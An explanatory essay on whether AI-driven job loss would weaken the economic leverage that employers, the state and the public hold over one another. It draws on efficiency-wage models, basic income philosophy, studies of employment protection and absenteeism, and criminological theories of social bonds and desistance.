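# Social order when AI removes economic leverage over people

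## What is economic leverage over people, and how could AI remove it?

Economic leverage is the power to influence someone's conduct by giving or withholding work, pay or other income. For example, a café manager has leverage over staff when the Saturday shifts go to whoever turns up on time. Leverage often works without anyone making a threat. A delivery driver stays sober at the wheel partly because a conviction would end the job, and a student may do so because a future employer could check their record. Artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this leverage by taking over the work that people now sell. If machines made goods plentiful and employers no longer needed human labour, nobody could discipline workers by threatening dismissal, and workers could no longer put pressure on an employer or a government by threatening to stop work.

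The worry is about social order, which means that most people follow shared rules most of the time and others respond predictably when someone breaks them. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road helps maintain social order, and so does an officer who tickets a driver who runs it. A society can have social order and still have a fair amount of crime and some unfair rules.

Formal and informal sanctions both support social order. A formal sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes under its rules, such as a parking fine. An informal sanction is a penalty that other people impose without any official procedure, as when neighbours stop lending tools to a man who never returns them. Economic leverage can work through either kind. For example, a firm may dismiss an employee for theft after a hearing, and customers may stop going to a shop because the owner is rude.

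Accountability is the duty of a person or institution to answer for its conduct to someone who can penalize failure. A builder is accountable for a leaking roof while the client still holds the final payment. Once the client has paid in full, and if there is no court or review site to turn to, the builder would explain the leak only out of courtesy.

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work or seek work. A student, a plumber and a retired judge would each receive the same sum every month. The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity, uses this definition on its website. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), published on the same site, reviews the case for such payments as AI spreads.

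### Who holds leverage over whom

Employers and the state hold leverage over individuals, and it influences how people behave in life generally. Someone convicted for a fight on a Saturday night can lose a job that has nothing to do with the fight, and a benefits office can stop payments to a claimant who misses an appointment.

Organisations also hold leverage over how their own staff do their jobs. Nurses log every dose of morphine, and police officers switch on their cameras, partly because their pay and promotion depend on it. This matters to outsiders too, because a rule that binds a hospital protects patients only if its staff follow it.

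People also have economic leverage over institutions, because governments need taxes and firms need workers and customers. They can strike, shop elsewhere or, at greater risk, refuse to pay taxes. Some writers therefore expect people to lose political power if AI replaces their labour. Votes and lawsuits also give people some control over institutions, but they are not economic leverage.

One change in technology can end several of these ties at once. If a port replaces its dockers with machines, it can no longer threaten to fire them, and they can no longer close the port by striking.

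### Three futures

How much leverage AI would remove depends heavily on who receives what the machines produce. Under shared abundance, everyone has an ample income without working, and nobody can take it away as a punishment. Under concentrated abundance, the machines produce just as much, but most people live on what the machines' owners or the state choose to grant them. Under partial displacement, a poorer and more familiar future, many people lose their work and get little to replace the lost income, while the rest keep their jobs.

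Abundance does not make everything free. A flat in a city centre would still have a price however cheap robots became, so people would still need an income, and somebody might still be able to deny them one.

| Future | Employers and the state over individuals | Organisations over their own staff | The public over institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abundance | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker through labour; custom survives |
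| Concentrated abundance | Stronger, for whoever grants the income | Stronger over the few staff who remain | Weaker through labour, taxes and custom |
| Partial displacement | Stronger over people in work; weaker over people with nothing left to lose | Stronger | Weaker, except where workers are hard to replace |

Only shared abundance fits the simple picture in which economic leverage over people disappears. A nurse with a secure and ample income could quit over a rule she dislikes, so the hospital would have to rely on something else to get her to follow its rules, such as professional pride or the threat of losing her licence. Strikes by the public would no longer have much effect, but people with money could still choose where to spend it.

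Concentrated abundance largely strengthens economic leverage over people rather than removing it. An employee who loses one job can look for another, but a person whose rent, food and medicine all depend on a single grant has nowhere else to go, and so has more reason to please whoever pays it. The public's own leverage is weakest in this case, because the owners do not need people's work, the state draws its revenue from the owners, and a boycott does little to hurt a firm whose owners supplied the customers' money.

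If AI displaces only some workers, employers may gain leverage over the rest. When fifty people apply for every vacancy, those with jobs will put up with a good deal to keep them. But people who have given up looking for work have no job to lose, and if the state pays them little or nothing, they have no benefits to lose either. Fears about crime and disorder mostly concern this second group.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) formally models concentrated abundance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do both the mental and the physical work of humans. The model starts from a standard formula for output, $Y = A(K + K_{AGI})^{\alpha}L^{\beta}$, where $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ is ordinary capital such as machines, $K_{AGI}$ is AI capital and $L$ is human labour. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure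 how strongly output responds to capital and to labour. Workers earn what an extra unit of their labour adds to output, so the wage is $w = \beta A(K + K_{AGI})^{\alpha}L^{\beta-1}$. Stiefenhofer argues that firms will keep replacing people with AI until $L$ reaches zero, and that the wage then falls to zero too.

That last step does not follow. Since $\beta$ is less than 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so in this formula the wage of the few remaining workers rises without limit as $L$ shrinks. Workers' total share of output, $wL/Y$, stays fixed at $\beta$ however much AI the firms install. The wage collapses only if $\beta$ itself falls towards zero, meaning that production stops depending on human labour, and a second version of the model assumes this. Stiefenhofer then defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income, human and AI, that goes to humans. This fraction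 shrinks because the model assumes that human wages decay exponentially as AI does more of the work. So the model describes a world that does not need human labour, where those who own the AI hold economic power, but it gives no independent reason to expect that world.

Stiefenhofer also expects demand to collapse, because firms would produce more while fewer people could afford to buy. If so, the public would keep some leverage as customers after losing it as workers, and owners would have a selfish reason to share. But owners could instead spend the proceeds on themselves or on more machines, and then they might have little need for the public as customers.

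### How far the premise holds in late 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has risen very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index covers only jobs that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, so it leaves out physical work such as fitting a boiler or lifting a patient.

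American employment has barely changed. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163.6 million people in work in November 2026, against 163.8 million a year earlier. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, but the labour force also shrank by about a million people, and the share of the population in work slipped from 59.6% to 59.3%. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). But he saw signs of AI replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

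Weaker demand for labour can lower pay before it reduces the number of jobs, because most adults have to work for whatever wage they can get. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026) shows that private-industry wages and salaries fell by 0.6% after inflation in the year to September 2026. A fall of that size could have many causes, and the Bureau does not link it to AI.

Labour's share of income, the part of what the economy earns that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is the figure that best fits the worry about losing economic leverage. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Another measure, employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. On this measure, 2026 is on course to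 be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

Most of that decline is too old for AI to explain. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that workers' share of income in nonfarm business peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Roughly 9 to 12 of the 13 points lost since the peak were therefore lost before today's AI systems existed. AI may speed up the trend, but so far income has drifted towards owners over decades while the economy still employs nearly everyone who looks for work.

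Barr left open who will gain from AI. If competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, the gains could spread widely, as they did with the internet. If a handful of companies win, the gains will go to their owners. Mureithi, citing an Al Jazeera explainer, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, while Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "Universal High Income." The difference could matter a lot for leverage, because a share that someone owns outright is hard to take away, whereas a government that pays an income can attach conditions to it later. Mureithi also raises the suspicion that the motive for a guaranteed payment could be to win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays in a few hands.

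### The claim that employment enforces the social contract

How much the loss of economic leverage would affect social order depends on how much that order relies on it now. Love and Ax (2026) make the boldest claim about this in *The Displacement Inversion*, a white paper from April. They call employment "the primary enforcement mechanism of the social contract", the implicit bargain by which people accept common rules in return for the benefits of living under them. They argue that people obey laws and keep up civic norms mainly because they would lose their place in the economy if they didn't, and only secondarily because of innate morality. They predict that if AI displaced a significant fraction of knowledge workers and nothing replaced their jobs, crime and radicalisation would rise measurably within 12 to 36 months.

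The paper warrants some caution. Brice Love's co-author, Ax, is an AI system, and the publisher, The Box Commons, is a standards body for professional credentials. The paper proposes a revocable credential that would give people something to lose once their jobs had gone, so both authors and publisher have a stake in the diagnosis. Much of the argument rests on short summaries of other people's studies, which need checking against the originals.

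Some of the paper's own evidence also fits its claim poorly. Love and Ax attribute the fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, to middle-class people who still had jobs and feared losing them. If that fear keeps people in line, it should have restrained this group. They call wartime London their strongest evidence, because both jobs and society survived the bombing. Yet they also report that crime in England and Wales rose by 60% between 1939 and 1945, when war production was creating work. They contrast this with occupied France, where they put participation in the black market at 70–90%, and attribute the difference to employment, though hunger and hatred of the occupier would explain it at least as well.

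Love and Ax back their forecast with a computer simulation of 1,000 people, in which 40% lose their work over 12 weeks and receive 60% of the usual income. Without the credential scheme, every displaced person is trading on the black market within a year. But the simulated people follow rules based on Love and Ax's reading of the literature, so the result restates their theory and cannot test it. They also assume that mass displacement would leave "no enforcers at all", though police and courts might remain after other jobs are gone.

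Employment figures offer a simpler check. In November 2026 about 112 million Americans aged 16 and over had no job, some two in five of the population that the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys (which excludes prisoners). Most of them were retired, studying, caring for someone or otherwise outside the labour force, and nobody supposes that they had mostly stopped following the rules. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a pensioner has a pension to protect, a student a career, and a parent at home a partner's wage. But this changes the claim to say that people follow the rules because they have something to lose, which need not be a job.

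## How does the threat of losing a job keep people in line?

The threat of dismissal works only if losing the job would hurt, and it hurts less when another job is easy to find. In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki used this to explain why big business had opposed government borrowing and spending to create jobs in the 1930s, in the United States and France for example. He believed that such programmes could keep everyone in work and would raise firms' profits. But if jobs were always plentiful, he argued, dismissal would no longer frighten workers. They would strike more readily and bosses would lose authority, and he thought business leaders valued discipline and political stability more than profits.

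Part of this is guesswork about motives. Many businessmen may simply have believed that deficits were dangerous. Kalecki's answer, that obstinate ignorance usually has political motives behind it, is hard to test. But people with very different politics from Kalecki's have also thought that fear of dismissal restrains workers. In the late 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued that workers' fear of losing their jobs kept them from demanding higher wages and so helped to contain inflation, as Hillman and Kirchschlaeger (2026) recount in *AI Lays Bare the Authoritarianism of Modern Work. Time to Rethink Education*.

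Kalecki also considered what might replace the threat of dismissal. In Nazi Germany, which had full employment, he wrote that "political pressure replaces the economic pressure of unemployment", by which he meant anything from the suppression of trade unions to the concentration camp. In democracies, he expected governments to spend their way out of slumps, then cut back under pressure from business before workers became too confident.

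Under full employment, dismissed workers have little to fear because there are plenty of other jobs. AI could also weaken the threat of dismissal if it created shared abundance, because workers would no longer need a job.

### The wage that makes dismissal a threat

Shapiro and Stiglitz worked out how much an employer has to pay for dismissal to be a real threat in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). In their model, a worker either makes an effort or shirks, taking the wage and doing nothing for it. Effort costs the worker $e$, measured in money. The wage is $w$, and someone out of work receives a benefit $z$. Each month, the employer catches and dismisses a shirker with probability $q$, any worker loses the job for unrelated reasons with probability $b$, and an unemployed person finds a new job with probability $a$. The discount rate $r$ measures how much less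 people value money that comes a month later.

Let $V_N$ be the total value, now and in future, of having a job and making an effort, $V_S$ the value of having a job and shirking, and $V_U$ the value of being unemployed. Then:

$rV_N = w - e + b(V_U - V_N)$

$rV_S = w + (b + q)(V_U - V_S)$

The left side of each equation is like interest on a bank balance, where the balance is the value of the job. The right side is what the job yields in a month, plus the chance of losing it times the resulting change in value. A shirker saves $e$ but runs an extra risk $q$ of losing the job.

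At the lowest wage that produces effort, the worker is indifferent between working and shirking, so $V_N$ and $V_S$ are equal and we can call both $V_E$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $e = q(V_E - V_U)$. The effort a shirker saves this month equals the chance of getting caught times the loss from being fired, so the job must be worth $e/q$ more than unemployment.

What unemployment is worth depends on the benefit and on the chance of finding work: $rV_U = z + a(V_E - V_U)$. Subtracting this from the equation for an honest worker, and replacing $V_E - V_U$ with $e/q$, gives the condition for effort:

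$w \ge z + e + (e/q)(a + b + r)$

Suppose $z = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, both in thousands of dollars a month, with $q = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.02$ and $r = 0.005$. Then $e/q$ is 5, the bracket is 0.225, and the wage must be at least 1 + 0.5 + 1.125 = 2.625, or $2,625 a month.

If AI takes over many jobs, so that finding a new one takes twenty months on average instead of five, $a$ falls to 0.05 and the required wage falls to $1,875. Employers can then pay $750 less for the same effort, or keep paying $2,625 and demand more. At $2,625, dismissal would cost an honest worker $15,000 in lost value instead of $5,000, and the employer could raise the cost of effort from $500 to about $930 before shirking became worthwhile. Partial displacement therefore gives employers more leverage over the people still in work.

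| Change from the starting case | Wage needed per month |
|---|---|
| None | $2,625 |
| A new job takes 20 months to find instead of 5 | $1,875 |
| A new job takes two weeks to find | $11,625 |
| The employer catches shirkers five times as often | $1,725 |
| The out-of-work benefit rises by $500 | $3,125 |

Kalecki's full employment is the extreme version of the two-week case. If a dismissed worker could start elsewhere the same afternoon, no wage would be high enough to prevent shirking. Monitoring can partly make up for this, and software that tracks workers more closely would let employers enforce effort at lower pay.

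The model exaggerates how much discipline depends on unemployment, because it assumes that all workers are identical and so dismissal carries no stigma. As Shapiro and Stiglitz acknowledge, dismissed workers may also have to move house, lose the use of skills that only one firm values, or look for work with a bad reference. Fear of these consequences can keep people working hard even at full employment. Shapiro and Stiglitz thought unemployment mattered most as a discipline in lower-paid, less skilled manual jobs.

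They also discuss having workers put down a deposit, which they would forfeit if caught shirking. Abundance might make this substitute for the threat of job loss more practical, because many workers today can't afford a deposit but most could if everyone were rich. However, an employer who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to falsely accuse workers of shirking, and greater wealth would not change that.

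### Adding a basic income

Suppose the government pays everyone a basic income $B$ on top of the existing wage or benefit. A worker then has $w + B$ and an unemployed person has $z + B$, so the difference is still $w - z$. If satisfaction rises in a straight line with money, as the model assumes, a dismissed worker loses as much satisfaction as before.

Most people care less about an extra thousand dollars when they are already rich, and a common way to represent this is logarithmic utility. Doubling someone's income then adds the same satisfaction whether they start with $1,000 a month or $10,000. Suppose that a job has to provide ln 2 more utility than unemployment before the worker will make an effort. The condition becomes:

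$\ln(w + B) - \ln(z + B) \ge \ln 2$

The job must therefore at least double the person's income. That means $w + B \ge 2(z + B)$, so the wage must be at least $2z + B$. With a benefit of $1,000, the employer must pay at least $2,000 if there is no basic income, $5,000 if the basic income is $3,000, and $12,000 if it is $10,000.

In this model, unconditional income weakens the threat only because extra money matters less to richer people. Someone who is fired still loses the same amount of money, since they receive the basic income with or without the job. How much leverage employers would lose therefore depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra money as they get richer, and someone saving for a house by the sea may care for a long time.

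A small basic income could even strengthen employers' hold if it replaced unemployment benefit. In the logarithmic case, replacing a $1,000 benefit with a $1,000 basic income cuts the required wage from $2,000 to $1,000. People lose the benefit when they find work but keep the basic income, so the switch makes unemployment less attractive relative to working. Employers would have to pay more than before only if the basic income exceeded $2,000.

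### What happens when jobs become safer

If the theory is right, people should work less hard once their employer can no longer easily dismiss them. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, tested this with 858 people whom a large Italian bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will during their first twelve weeks, after which Italian law protected them strongly. Absence through illness rose from 0.68% of working time during probation to 1.50% afterwards, and adjusting for the season, the branch and any steady trend over time barely changed the result. In the journal version, *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (2005), they add that the rise was clearest among men. They also argue that if new staff were gradually learning the office's norms, absence would have risen smoothly instead of jumping when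 probation ended.

Absence more than doubled, but only from about 1.6 days to 3.6 over a year of 240 working days. Staff who had much less reason to fear the sack still came in 98.5% of the time. Pay and hopes of promotion were presumably part of the reason, so this doesn't show how they would behave with no economic leverage over them at all. The extra days off weren't necessarily shirking, either. Ichino and Riphahn point out that people who come in sick may infect their colleagues.

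Comparisons between different groups of workers also suggest that people miss more work when they are harder to dismiss, but these are less convincing. German public employees over 40 with 15 years' service were almost impossible to dismiss, and they missed 6.7% of their working time, compared with 4.3% for other public employees. But they were also older, and adjusting for age, health and other differences reduced the gap to about 1.6 percentage points.

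The bank's new staff became harder to dismiss, but they would have lost as much income as before if dismissed. *Unemployment Insurance as a Worker Indiscipline Device* (Lusher, Schnorr and Taylor, 2019) examined what happens when workers have more financial protection against job loss. During the recession that began in 2007, the United States extended unemployment benefits by different amounts at different times in Washington, Maryland and Virginia. The study matched these changes to the speed of nearly 2,000 cashiers in 39 supermarkets. An extra 18 weeks of benefits lengthened the average transaction, which took just under two minutes, by 2.43 seconds, or about 2%. The effect was larger among slow cashiers, who were probably nearer to dismissal. In a national time-use survey, the same extension raised the share of the working day that people spent not working from 6.7% to about 7%.

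The cost of losing a job affects effort roughly as Shapiro and Stiglitz predicted, but only slightly. A few more months of unemployment benefits is a far smaller change than a comfortable income for life, so nobody can safely extrapolate from one to the other.

Dismissal can also improve conduct without frightening anyone, by removing the people who behave badly. In 2004 Chicago let head teachers dismiss staff in their first five years without a hearing. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort* (Jacob, 2013) found that absences fell by roughly 10%, mostly because of changes in who was teaching. Only the young, untenured teachers showed signs of responding to the threat itself, and only modestly. In the shared-abundance future, a hospital could still improve conduct this way by removing a careless nurse, even if the nurse didn't mind going.

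Fear of losing a job can also make people work worse. Oliveira, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Does removing job security foster healthy and effective organisations*, reviewed 119 studies from the public and private sectors and found that insecurity went with less commitment, poorer performance and more people leaving. Poor performance could cause some of the insecurity, since people who do their jobs badly have good reason to feel insecure. But Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2020), in *Job Insecurity*, offer a theoretical reason why insecurity might itself lower performance. In their model, a worker who may turn out to be a poor fit can keep the job for longer by delaying the firm's discovery of this, which reduces output. People in the model are least productive when their jobs are moderately secure.

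Owners may still benefit from weaker job protection. *Employment Protection, Job Insecurity, and Job Mobility* (2023) found that after Italy made it easier for firms with more than 15 employees to dismiss new hires, the new hires feared job loss more. *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy* (Ciminelli and Franco, 2025) found that productivity in these firms rose by 1% relative to smaller firms, while labour's share of output had fallen by 0.7 percentage points after five years. Fear may have contributed, but the firms also invested more in equipment.

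None of these studies measured how people behave outside work. A bank clerk who took two more sick days a year was not necessarily more likely to steal a bicycle or drive drunk. The clerk also still had a good job to lose, and might have stayed out of trouble to keep it. AI could take away the job itself, which these studies did not test.

The Shapiro–Stiglitz condition gives some reason to expect employers to have less hold over private life than over conduct at work. Employers see much of what happens at work, but they rarely hear about a fight on a Saturday night. Suppose some private misconduct is worth $500 a month to a worker, and the employer has a 1% chance each month of finding out and dismissing them. With the other numbers as in the starting case, the wage would have to be $12,750 before fear of dismissal alone would prevent the misconduct. Most people who earn far less than that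 behave decently anyway. The police can raise the chance that an employer finds out, and a conviction has other penalties besides lost earnings.

### Would losing this leverage be a gain?

Many supporters of basic income think employers should never have had this power. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that a higher unconditional income gives people more choice over the work they do as well as more to spend. They can take a lower-paid job they like, work part-time, or start a business. *Exit strategy or exit trap* (2022) quotes a later passage in which he writes that the main effect would be to increase people's bargaining power "by multiplying exit options".

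*Why we demand an unconditional basic income* (Widerquist, 2011) makes the argument about domination more directly, claiming that a free person must have the effective power to refuse to serve others. Governments and private owners have claimed nearly all the land and other resources that people could once have lived on, so most people have to work for someone who controls those resources, even though they can turn down any particular employer. A basic income restores the power to refuse only if it covers basic needs, and Widerquist criticises Van Parijs for asking only for the highest income that society can sustain, which might be too little to live on. A sufficient basic income would also protect a parent whose spouse controls the family's money.

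The logarithmic model supports part of this. With no benefit and no basic income, the required wage $2z + B$ is zero, so someone with nothing else to live on will work hard for any pay. But being able to refuse a job doesn't necessarily give a worker bargaining power. If AI could do the job, the employer might be happy for the worker to refuse.

The main reply is that somebody still has to do unpleasant but necessary work, such as clearing blocked sewers, and perhaps nobody will if everyone is free to refuse. The political scientist Alex Gourevitch argues in *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) that the case for basic income as liberation rests on an illusion about necessary labour. He would rather people shared the work, according to the socialist magazine Jacobin (2022). A related complaint is that people who live on a basic income without working exploit those who work.

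Widerquist replies to the charge of exploitation that people who own nothing already give something in return by respecting other people's claims to property. This justifies some payment, but a modern basic income would buy far more than anyone could gather from unclaimed land, and other people's work supplies the difference. Widerquist's later essay *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal* argues that a rich society should pay sewer workers enough that they choose the work gladly. Widerquist adds that only a small portion of today's work is essential, and that a society that makes work compulsory has to decide what to do with people who refuse. Widerquist finds only two answers in the literature, leaving them destitute or, as the nineteenth-century writer Bellamy proposed, jailing them.

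Automation answers the charge of exploitation fairly well, because if machines produce the goods, people who live on a basic income are not living off anyone else's labour. It answers the practical objection only if machines can do the unpleasant jobs. Much of the recent progress, including the jump in Remote Labor Index scores, has been in work delivered online, so AI might replace illustrators and accountants well before it replaces people who clear sewers.

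AI need not replace every worker to make the threat of job loss unnecessary. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $4,000 a month and no other benefit, and people will do a certain unpleasant job properly only if it quadruples their income. The job must then pay $12,000 a month on top of the basic income. If 30 in every 100 adults had to do such work, their wages would cost 90% as much as the entire basic income. If machines reduced the number to 3, the wages would cost 9% as much, and a rich society could probably afford to pay people to do the work instead of frightening them into it.

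## What does social bond theory predict if paid work disappears?

A job may keep people out of trouble after hours as well as at work, and criminologists have several theories about why. One of the oldest is based on a person's "stake in conformity", meaning what they could lose if caught breaking rules. The American sociologist Jackson Toby set out the idea in *Social Disorganization and Stake in Conformity* (1957) to explain why theft was so common in the United States, a rich country where hardly anyone stole out of hunger.

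Toby thought some boys were more likely to steal because they had less to lose. A middle-class boy who took up burglary would risk his teachers' approval, his family's good name and a probable career. A boy who had failed at school and already had a bad name risked little, and stealing could win him the respect of a gang. A common explanation for theft was that parents and neighbours in slums supervised their boys too loosely. Toby thought this explained why some neighbourhoods had more theft than others, but not why most boys in the worst neighbourhoods stayed out of court, or why girls in the same streets stole much less. Money wasn't the attraction either, since young thieves took small sums at great risk.

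Most of a person's stake in following the rules isn't money. For a schoolboy, it includes the career he expects to have. If AI eliminated careers, a guaranteed income would still cover his housing and food, but he would need another reason to do his homework.

Toby also argued that a neighbourhood full of people with little to lose has more crime than their individual inclinations would suggest, because boys seldom steal without the support of friends. So if AI caused a town's main employers to close, crime might rise more than if the same number of people lost their jobs in scattered places. He also thought resentment came from comparison, because slum boys were well off beside the poor of Europe or Asia but compared themselves with film stars and captains of industry. If abundance were concentrated in a few hands, people would have plenty of such comparisons to make. But Toby argued from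 case histories and general observation, and measured none of this.

### Four bonds, with and without a job

Travis Hirschi developed a fuller theory in *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), which argues that people obey rules because of four bonds to conventional society. Attachment is caring what other people think. Commitment is what someone has invested in a conventional life, such as years of training, and it comes closest to Toby's stake. Involvement is the time that conventional activities take up, and belief is the conviction that the rules deserve respect. Hirschi tested the theory on school pupils who reported their own offences, so the original evidence came from people whose careers were mostly still ahead of them.

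Suppose Denise drives a school bus, and a cousin offers her money to keep stolen bicycles in her garage. If she lost her job to self-driving buses but kept the same income, how much weaker would her reason to refuse be?

Some of Denise's attachment to other people comes from work. She would be mortified if the other drivers or the parents on her route heard about the bicycles. Open Oregon's *Social Control Theories*, a textbook chapter, includes employers and co-workers among the people whose opinion counts. But Denise cares more about what her mother and daughter think, and she will still have them when the job ends. Someone who lives alone might lose most of their company with the job, and would need a club, a congregation or helpful neighbours to replace it.

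Close ties don't always lead people to obey the law, however. In *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Collier describes the Italian Americans of Boston's West End in the 1950s, who cared little about their jobs and spent their evenings with the same relatives and old friends. They kept one another in line through gossip and ridicule. But they also bullied boys for doing well at school, and thought it cold, even immoral, to put a formal rule above family interests. In a group like that, attachment might lead Denise to take the bicycles.

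Commitment depends most on paid work. A conviction would probably end Denise's career as a school bus driver and erase the seniority she has built up. As Uggen and Wakefield (2008) note in their review, *What have we Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Work and Crime?*, the same reasoning suggests that arrest should frighten people with jobs more than people without them. Once the buses drive themselves, Denise still has her good name and perhaps a marriage to protect, but an unconditional income gives her no further reason to avoid crime. To replace the job, she would need something else that takes years to build and that misconduct can destroy, such as a position of trust in a sports club.

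The bus also filled her mornings and afternoons, but this is a weak reason to expect good behaviour. Storing bicycles takes no time, and even a burglary takes only an hour or so. Simply Psychology's *Social Control Theory of Crime* reports that later research found involvement mattered less than attachment and commitment. Hirschi himself thought that too much work could be bad for teenagers, and Uggen and Wakefield cite later studies in which teenagers who put work ahead of school were more delinquent.

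Belief is the bond that depends least on having a job. Denise thinks stealing is wrong because she grew up thinking so. She might change her mind if she decided that the owners of the self-driving buses had cheated her, so belief may depend more on how people share the gains from AI than on whether they work.

Hirschi's theory therefore predicts that Denise becomes somewhat more likely to say yes, mainly because she has less invested. The effect could be larger for a 17-year-old boy with no children and no reputation, since the career he hopes for may be most of what he has to lose. Simply Psychology also reports a 2022 meta-analysis of 32 studies in which pupils with stronger bonds to school misbehaved less, even after allowing for self-control. But some of those pupils presumably valued school because it led to a job, so their bond to school could also weaken if paid work disappeared.

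### Work and marriage as turning points

Robert Sampson and John Laub applied the idea to adults. In their age-graded theory of informal social control, ties to parents and school restrain people when they are young, and ties to work and marriage do so later. The theory is meant to explain both why people start offending and why they stop ("desistance"), according to *Understanding Desistance from Crime*. In *Crime in the Making* (1993), Sampson and Laub reanalysed the records of 500 delinquent boys from Boston and a comparison group. Delinquents who held stable jobs between 17 and 25 committed less crime between 25 and 32, even after adjusting for intelligence, earlier arrests and other differences.

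They later interviewed 52 of the men, by then about 70, and concluded that many had stopped committing crimes without deciding to. These men had gradually put so much into a job or a marriage that they didn't want to risk losing it. A basic income can't work this way, because people neither build it up nor risk losing it. Marriage still could, so the theory implies that marriage would matter more in a world without jobs, and that young offenders who stayed single would take longer to stop.

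The evidence that stable work reduces offending has weaknesses. Skardhamar and Savolainen (2012), in *Does employment contribute to desistance?*, note that Sampson and Laub's measure of job stability included the employer's view of the man's reliability, which may reflect the man more than the job. They also cite a study of a later generation of American juvenile offenders that found no link between stable work and offending.

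### What a job supplies besides money

In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where most families had lost their wages when the textile factory closed. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity.

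These overlap with Hirschi's bonds, but Jahoda was explaining how people feel and function, and her work gives no particular reason to expect crime. Most of the Marienthal families became resigned, and they borrowed fewer library books despite having far more time to read. If Denise reacted as they did, she would be more likely to stop getting dressed in the morning than to start hiding bicycles.

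Marienthal is a poor guide to shared abundance because its villagers lost income as well as work, and the poorest families tended to be the most apathetic. Benefit rules also discouraged the villagers from taking odd jobs. People who lost their work but kept a good income might do much better.

Philosophers disagree about whether other activities could supply what work now provides. John Danaher argues that people can find community, status and the chance to contribute in hobbies and volunteering, and that they mostly don't because work takes up their time. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, replies that people's histories shape what they find meaningful, so someone who loses the work they have built a life around can't simply swap it for another good activity. Scripter's argument is about meaning rather than crime, but if it's right,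 people who lose their work in mid-career will find it harder to adjust than children who grow up without expecting a career.

### The case that jobs change very little

Hirschi later developed the main rival theory with Michael Gottfredson. *A General Theory of Crime* (1990) argues that people who offend differ from others mainly in having less self-control, which it traces to upbringing. People who act on impulse commit more crimes and also find it harder to get and keep good jobs, so workers would commit fewer crimes than the unemployed even if having a job had no effect on crime. On this view, self-control explains both why Denise kept her job and why she refuses the bicycles, so she will go on refusing them after the job ends.

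Mass job loss from AI would test social bond theory. The unemployed today include more than their share of impulsive people. If AI replaced accountants and bus drivers wholesale, careful people would lose their jobs too. If impulsiveness alone explains the higher crime rate among the unemployed, that rate should then fall towards the average. But if having a job restrains people, as the theory holds, many of the newly unemployed should start to offend more. Plant closures allow a smaller test, because reliable workers lose their jobs along with the rest.

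### Did Norwegian offenders stop before they found work?

Researchers can also separate the theories by looking at timing. They often compare how much the same person offends with and without a job, which removes lasting differences between people, such as upbringing. But suppose a man gives up crime in January and finds work in June. His average rate of offending will be lower after June than before it, even if the job made no difference.

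*Changes in Criminal Offending Around the Time of Job Entry* (Skardhamar and Savolainen, 2014) tracked the timing of offences by 783 Norwegian repeat offenders who entered stable employment between 2001 and 2006. Offending should fall after the job starts if jobs are turning points, but before it starts if men first grow out of crime and then find work. Most of the men had stopped offending before they started work, and on average getting the job brought no further reduction. Fewer than 2% fitted the turning-point pattern, in which a man takes a job while still actively offending and then cuts back sharply.

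Their 2012 working paper used a larger sample of 1,063 men, all of whom had at least five convictions for serious offences between 1992 and 2000. Half had 14 or more. The men had worked little in the preceding years, and then found a job that lasted at least six months. About 73% offended at a low rate throughout the three years before the job. About 25% had offended more, but cut back steeply before they started work. The remaining 2% had the highest rate, and were the only group whose offending continued to fall substantially after they started work.

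Skardhamar and Savolainen found that the typical man went two years or more without offending before he found stable work, which is fairly strong evidence that a job isn't necessary for giving up crime. But the study included only men who eventually got such a job, fewer than one in five of the 6,016 with similar histories, and some may have stopped offending because they hoped to find one. Skardhamar and Savolainen also suggest that Norway's generous welfare state let the men wait, whereas Americans in the same position might have had to take a job sooner.

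The study was designed to examine what happens when people find work, whereas AI would take work away. The working paper's results on job loss are less reassuring. Men who lost their jobs again were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend in a given month than those who stayed employed. Skardhamar and Savolainen call this difference small, but it is large relative to the average monthly risk of about 5% that their estimates imply. They couldn't tell whether losing the job caused the difference, because the men who kept their jobs may already have been further along in giving up crime.

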